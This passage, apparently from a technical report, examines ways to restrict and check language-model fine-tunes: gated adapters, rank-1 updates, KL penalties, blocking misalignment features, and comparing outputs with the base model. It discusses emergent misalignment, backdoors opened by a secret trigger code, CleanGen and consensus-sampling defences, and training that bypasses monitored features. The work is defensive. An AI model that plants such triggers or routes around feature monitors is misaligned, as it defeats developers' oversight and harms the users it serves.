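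One suggested alternative to worst-case proofs is to argue about what typically happens, for instance by presuming that unexplained parts of a model are unrelated unless there is evidence of a connection. This might give realistic limits on accidental noise. It would be less reliable for a side effect that training had spread over many layers, because the small changes in each layer could reinforce one another.

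## Can a fine-tune be built so that less needs checking?

So far, the checker has had to work with whatever model the developer trained. A developer can also restrict the fine-tune in advance, making some side effects impossible or at least less likely.

The simplest restriction is a switch. An ordinary adapter adds BAx to a layer's output for every input, while a *gated adapter* computes

W₀x + g · BAx,

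where g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. If the gate stays shut in every layer throughout the prompt and the answer, the two models compute the same thing. This is the exact equality that ordinary fine-tuning rules out, and it holds however badly the adapter behaves when it is on. The guarantee covers every input on which the gate stays shut, so what remains to be checked is when it opens and what happens then.

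### A gate for billing questions

Suppose the company receives a million messages a day, of which 50,000 are about billing. It trains a small classifier to open the gate for billing questions. The gate opens for 98% of them and, by mistake, for 1% of other messages. Each day, the other 1,000 billing questions still get the old rambling answers. Of the 950,000 messages that aren't about billing, 940,500 get exactly the base model's distribution over answers, and 9,500 go through the adapter. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the average distance from the base model outside the scope is at most 0.01, whatever the adapter has learned.

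The company can measure the rate of false openings without judging any answers, since it only has to know whether the gate opened and whether the message was about billing. If the gate stays closed for 3,000 messages that aren't about billing, the 3/n limit puts the rate below 0.1%. But this rate is an average, and the errors may cluster. Questions about medicines that mention prices or packs look most like billing questions, so the gate could open for 40% of them even if the overall rate is only 1%. A malicious trainer could also build a gate that opens for a secret voucher code. If customers open the gate themselves by choosing "billing" from a menu, the company knows exactly when it opens, but some customers will choose the wrong option.

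No such gate can properly handle the pharmacy customer who asks in one message why she paid twice and whether to take both packs, because the first question should open the gate and the second should close it. Splitting the questions into two messages doesn't fully solve the problem. Even if the gate closes for the second message, the base model then reads a conversation that contains the adapter's short first reply, and its own longer reply might have mentioned that the second pack was a duplicate. The guarantee covers each answer given the conversation so far, but not the conversation as a whole.

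The software that runs the model usually stores activations from earlier parts of a conversation to save time. If it computes them with the adapter on and reuses them after the gate turns the adapter off, the adapter still influences the answer. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that act only after a fixed sequence of tokens at the end of the input, so the base model alone processes everything before that sequence. These adapters sometimes need a higher rank than ordinary ones to perform well.

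### Gates that leak

A gate can also work word by word. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) built an adapter that records which sequences of two or three tokens occurred in its training data. The adapter contributes only where the current text seems to match a recorded sequence, and a learned number between 0 and 1 scales its contribution. Before training, the record is empty, so the adapter is guaranteed to change nothing. Training removes this exact guarantee, because different subjects share phrases and the lookup sometimes confuses one sequence with another.

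Hou and Wang trained one such adapter to sort news articles and another to answer medical questions, then gave each the other's task. The adapters became active on 26% to 28% of tokens. Their contribution averaged only about 0.08% of the size of the activations, but the news adapter still changed about 316 of the model's answers to 4,183 medical questions (7.55%). About half of these changes were from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so accuracy only moved from 53.65% to 53.60%, and a developer who compared accuracy alone would have seen almost no side effect.

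The next table shows the drawbacks and benefits of the restriction for an eight-billion-weight Qwen model trained on 10,000 news articles. The legal score is the average accuracy on 12 tasks unrelated to the training.

| Method | News accuracy | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.5% | 71.9% |
| Ordinary adapter | 90.3% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary adapter, learning rate 10 times lower | 87.0% | 61.1% |
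| Ordinary adapter, learning rate 100 times lower | 82.2% | 68.5% |
| Gated adapter | 86.5% | 72.5% |

The gated adapter lost about a third of the improvement on news but kept the legal score. Gentler training also partly protected the legal score, but at the same news accuracy that score still fell by about 11 points. Each row comes from a single training run. The gated adapter also slowed text generation by about 22% in a test on a smaller model, although Hou and Wang expect better software to reduce this.

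For small ReLU networks, researchers can build a gate with a mathematical guarantee. Such a network computes a linear formula within each region of its input space. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) corrects a faulty region by adding a linear correction and a second small network that keeps the correction almost entirely inside the region. In one example, four straight lines enclose the region to be repaired, but nobody can draw such lines around the billing questions.

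### Small updates with large effects

Another approach is to make the update as simple as possible. A rank-1 adapter computes b(a · x), so it measures one quantity in the layer's input, x, and adds a multiple of one direction, b, to the layer's output. If x is at right angles to a, the adapter does nothing. *LoRAtorio* (2025) argues that inputs unlike the training data often lie nearly at right angles to the directions an adapter responds to, so adapters should hardly affect them. But ordinary training doesn't enforce this. When *LoRA on the Go* (2025) tested adapters for creative writing, mathematics and medical questions on each other's subjects, the adapters often did worse than the base model. The ordinary adapter in the table lost 27 points on legal tasks after training on news.

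Even a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model by training one such adapter on risky financial advice. They multiplied the adapter's output by a large factor, so the update was not weak, even though it was simple.

Rao and colleagues also warn against reading too much into such experiments. Further training on safe advice seemed to realign the model within about 40 examples and to protect it against more bad advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again.

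A fine-tune's effects can spread even without any change to the weights. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between its activations and the base model's over coding prompts. They then added three times this average to the base model's activations, leaving its weights unchanged. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested, and overall did so more often than the fine-tuned model. These requests test whether a model stops refusing, not whether it gives harmful advice unprompted. The result still means that a developer cannot judge how much behaviour may have changed from the number of altered weights or directions.

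### Turning existing parts up or down

A rank-1 update would be easier to check if somebody could examine its two directions before training. *Parameter decomposition* attempts to make this possible. It rewrites each weight matrix as

W = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

plus a small remainder. Every multiplier mᵢ starts at 1. The method chooses the pieces so that, on any given input, most of them can be switched off with little effect on the output. A language model then labels each piece by reading the text on which it matters. The developer fine-tunes only a few multipliers. Changing one of them from 1 to m alters the layer's output by (m − 1)u(v · x), which has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, except that training can no longer choose the directions.

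In an exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher used this method to make a model with 67 million weights forget German while keeping its English. He first trained the multipliers of 16 pieces, penalizing damage to English but, by an oversight, not to other languages. The fine-tuned model often lost its French, Spanish and Italian too, as did models fine-tuned with an ordinary rank-1 adapter. But with this method he could see why from the labels, because most of the 16 pieces concerned foreign languages in general, so he kept only the one whose label mentioned German alone.

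Training that single number reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance level, with little damage to English. The training needed as few as four German tokens, compared with 32 for the adapters, although the decomposition itself had already used German text. Predictions of French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but predictions of Italian got worse, because the piece also responded to Italian, which its label omitted.

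This method guarantees that training can only amplify, suppress or reverse chosen pieces of the model. The developer still has to trust that the labels are right, and the model cannot learn anything new this way. The billing company might find a piece that controls the length of answers, but it couldn't teach the model its new refund policy.

Others have tried training multipliers for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which would give a reviewer a readable list of the concepts that the fine-tune strengthened or weakened. That work is at an early stage and hasn't yet shown fewer side effects. The list would also omit whatever the autoencoder fails to capture and repeat mistaken descriptions of its features.

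### Penalties for leaving the base model

Most developers want the model to learn something new, so they may prefer to leave all the weights free and discourage unwanted changes. A common method adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

task loss + λK.

K is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token distributions of the fine-tuned and base models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. K is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

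The formula gives only a weak guarantee. K starts at zero. If training lowers the task loss from 2 to 1 and the total has not risen, then λK is at most 1. With λ = 0.1, K can therefore be as large as 10. By a standard inequality, the average total variation distance is at most √(K/2), so K must be no more than 0.02 to guarantee an average distance of at most 0.1 per token. When K is 10, the inequality rules out nothing. The developer can measure K after training and may find that it is much smaller, but the bound then applies only to the average over the text used for the measurement.

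The penalty may be computed on the wrong text. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compute it on the fine-tuning data. If the billing company did this, it would penalise the changes it wants in billing answers and would not measure changes to medical answers. The company could instead compute the penalty on old medical questions, then measure K on fresh ones. This would support a bound on the average K for similar questions, but not on K for any particular question.

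Despite the weak guarantee, the penalty often works. Kaczér and colleagues compared it with other defences while fine-tuning a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The next table shows their results for bad medical advice. A perfect defence would lower the first column to the base model's level. It would leave the second as high as it was without a defence, because giving bad medical advice was the task.

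| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, not fine-tuned | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Selected harmless data mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The steering defence uses the same idea as inoculation prompting, but instead of an instruction, it adds a persona vector for evil to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. This defence reduced misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 97% across the four datasets.

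The last defence selects harmless examples that already misaligned models predict much less accurately than an aligned model does. It reduced misalignment by 94% on average without weakening performance on the trained task. But this result may overstate its success, because Kaczér and colleagues tested general misalignment with 24 variants of Betley's eight questions. These can miss the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found in models trained on mixed data.

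The defences also interfered with some harmless tasks. One was to simplify algebra after the meanings of symbols such as + and × had been swapped. Models scored 30% to 38% on the three versions with swapped symbols after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% when trained with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Steering towards evil failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 66% to 91%, but training with strong steering lowered it to 38%. Most of Kaczér and colleagues' results come from single training runs. They also cite earlier work in which a little further training without the KL penalty brought the misalignment back.

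### Blocking particular features

A penalty on every change also resists the change the developer wants. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise only features linked to misalignment. They first fine-tune a Llama model on bad financial advice until it becomes misaligned, and look for sparse-autoencoder features that have changed. They keep 20 that pass a test in both directions: strengthening the change in the base model makes it misbehave, and reversing it in the misaligned model makes it behave better. They then train a new copy of the base model with the penalty

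λ · Σ max(0, zₖ − z⁰ₖ)²,

where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model being trained and z⁰ₖ its strength in the base model. For features that misalignment weakens, the subtraction is the other way round. The penalty is zero unless a listed feature moves in the harmful direction.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of general prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% were then incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other training subjects. Averaged over six of them, one setting cut misalignment by 93%, raised incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the trained task by 4%.

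When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the monitored one. New features in the monitored layer could now produce the bad behaviour, which suggests that training had bypassed the listed ones. Adding the new features to the list kept misalignment lower. A clean reading on the 20 listed features therefore gives a checker only weak evidence about a model that was trained to keep them clean.

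*Concept ablation*, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the penalty with a block. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for an unwanted concept, the software changes each activation h during training to

h − (v · h)v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v. Training then gains nothing by using the concept at that point in the model. The developer lifts the block afterwards, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the finished model's activations along v match the base model's, or that training hasn't used another direction for the same purpose. In Nadaf's similar experiment, the block also stopped the model from learning its task.

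Both methods require the developer to know which concept to block. After 2025, a developer can plan for emergent misalignment, but the billing company would have had to foresee that shorter answers might leave its customers without medical warnings.

### Running both models

A company can look for side effects instead of preventing them, by keeping the base model and comparing it with the fine-tuned one on every message. If the fine-tune is an adapter, this takes little extra memory, because switching the adapter off restores the base model. Having both models answer each message roughly doubles the computation. It is faster to have the base model check the fine-tuned model's answer, because a model can compute the probabilities of several existing tokens in one pass.

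*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a comparison against backdoors. While a suspect model writes, a second model computes the probability of each token. If the suspect model gives a token at least 20 times the probability that the second model gives it, the software replaces the token with the second model's choice. This lowered the success rates of five backdoor attacks from between 20% and 77% to 3% or less. Writing took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long, and the software replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts.

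The second model in these tests was a separate, weaker one. If the base model were used instead, the method would detect differences caused by the fine-tune but couldn't tell which were intended. For example, the billing assistant stops after two sentences by producing a token that ends the answer. The base model, which would have continued, may assign that token a very low probability. The software would then replace the token and undo the fine-tune's intended effect. On a medical question, the same replacement might restore the warning.

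Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine models in a way that gives a guarantee for every prompt. With the base model P₀ and the fine-tuned model P₁, the strictest version works as follows:

1. Choose one of the two models at random and have it write an answer y.
2. Accept y with a probability equal to the smaller of P₀(y) and P₁(y), divided by their average.
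3. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

In any round, the chance of writing y is the average of P₀(y) and P₁(y). Multiplying that by the fraction in step 2 gives the chance of both writing and accepting y, which is the smaller of P₀(y) and P₁(y). Over R rounds, an answer of any given kind is therefore at most R times as likely as it is from the base model alone. If the base model insults a customer once in a billion answers and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100 million, even if a voucher code makes the fine-tuned model do it every time. This limit holds even if nobody thought to test for insults or found the code. The guarantee does not help with common faults, because if the base model already omits a warning in 10% of its answers, ten times that rate is 100%.

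The system must also leave some questions unanswered. It gives no answer with probability Dᴿ, where D is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers. If D is 0.5 and R is 10, this happens about once in 1,000 messages. But over a 300-token answer, next-token differences of 0.01 can bring D to 0.95, which would leave about 60% of messages unanswered. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. On billing questions, where the company wants the two models to differ, the method would mostly give no answer or suppress the improvement.

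The company could fall back on the base model whenever the system refuses, which raises the limit only from R times the base model's rate to R + 1 times. But if the company accepts the base model's answers outside billing, it can send those messages to the base model, as a gate does. Only messages that open the gate then need the comparison. In the earlier example, that means comparing answers to 58,500 messages a day instead of a million, so writing a second answer to each would add about 6% to the computation. Reviewers would still have to decide which differences the company wanted, and about one in six of these messages would not be about billing.
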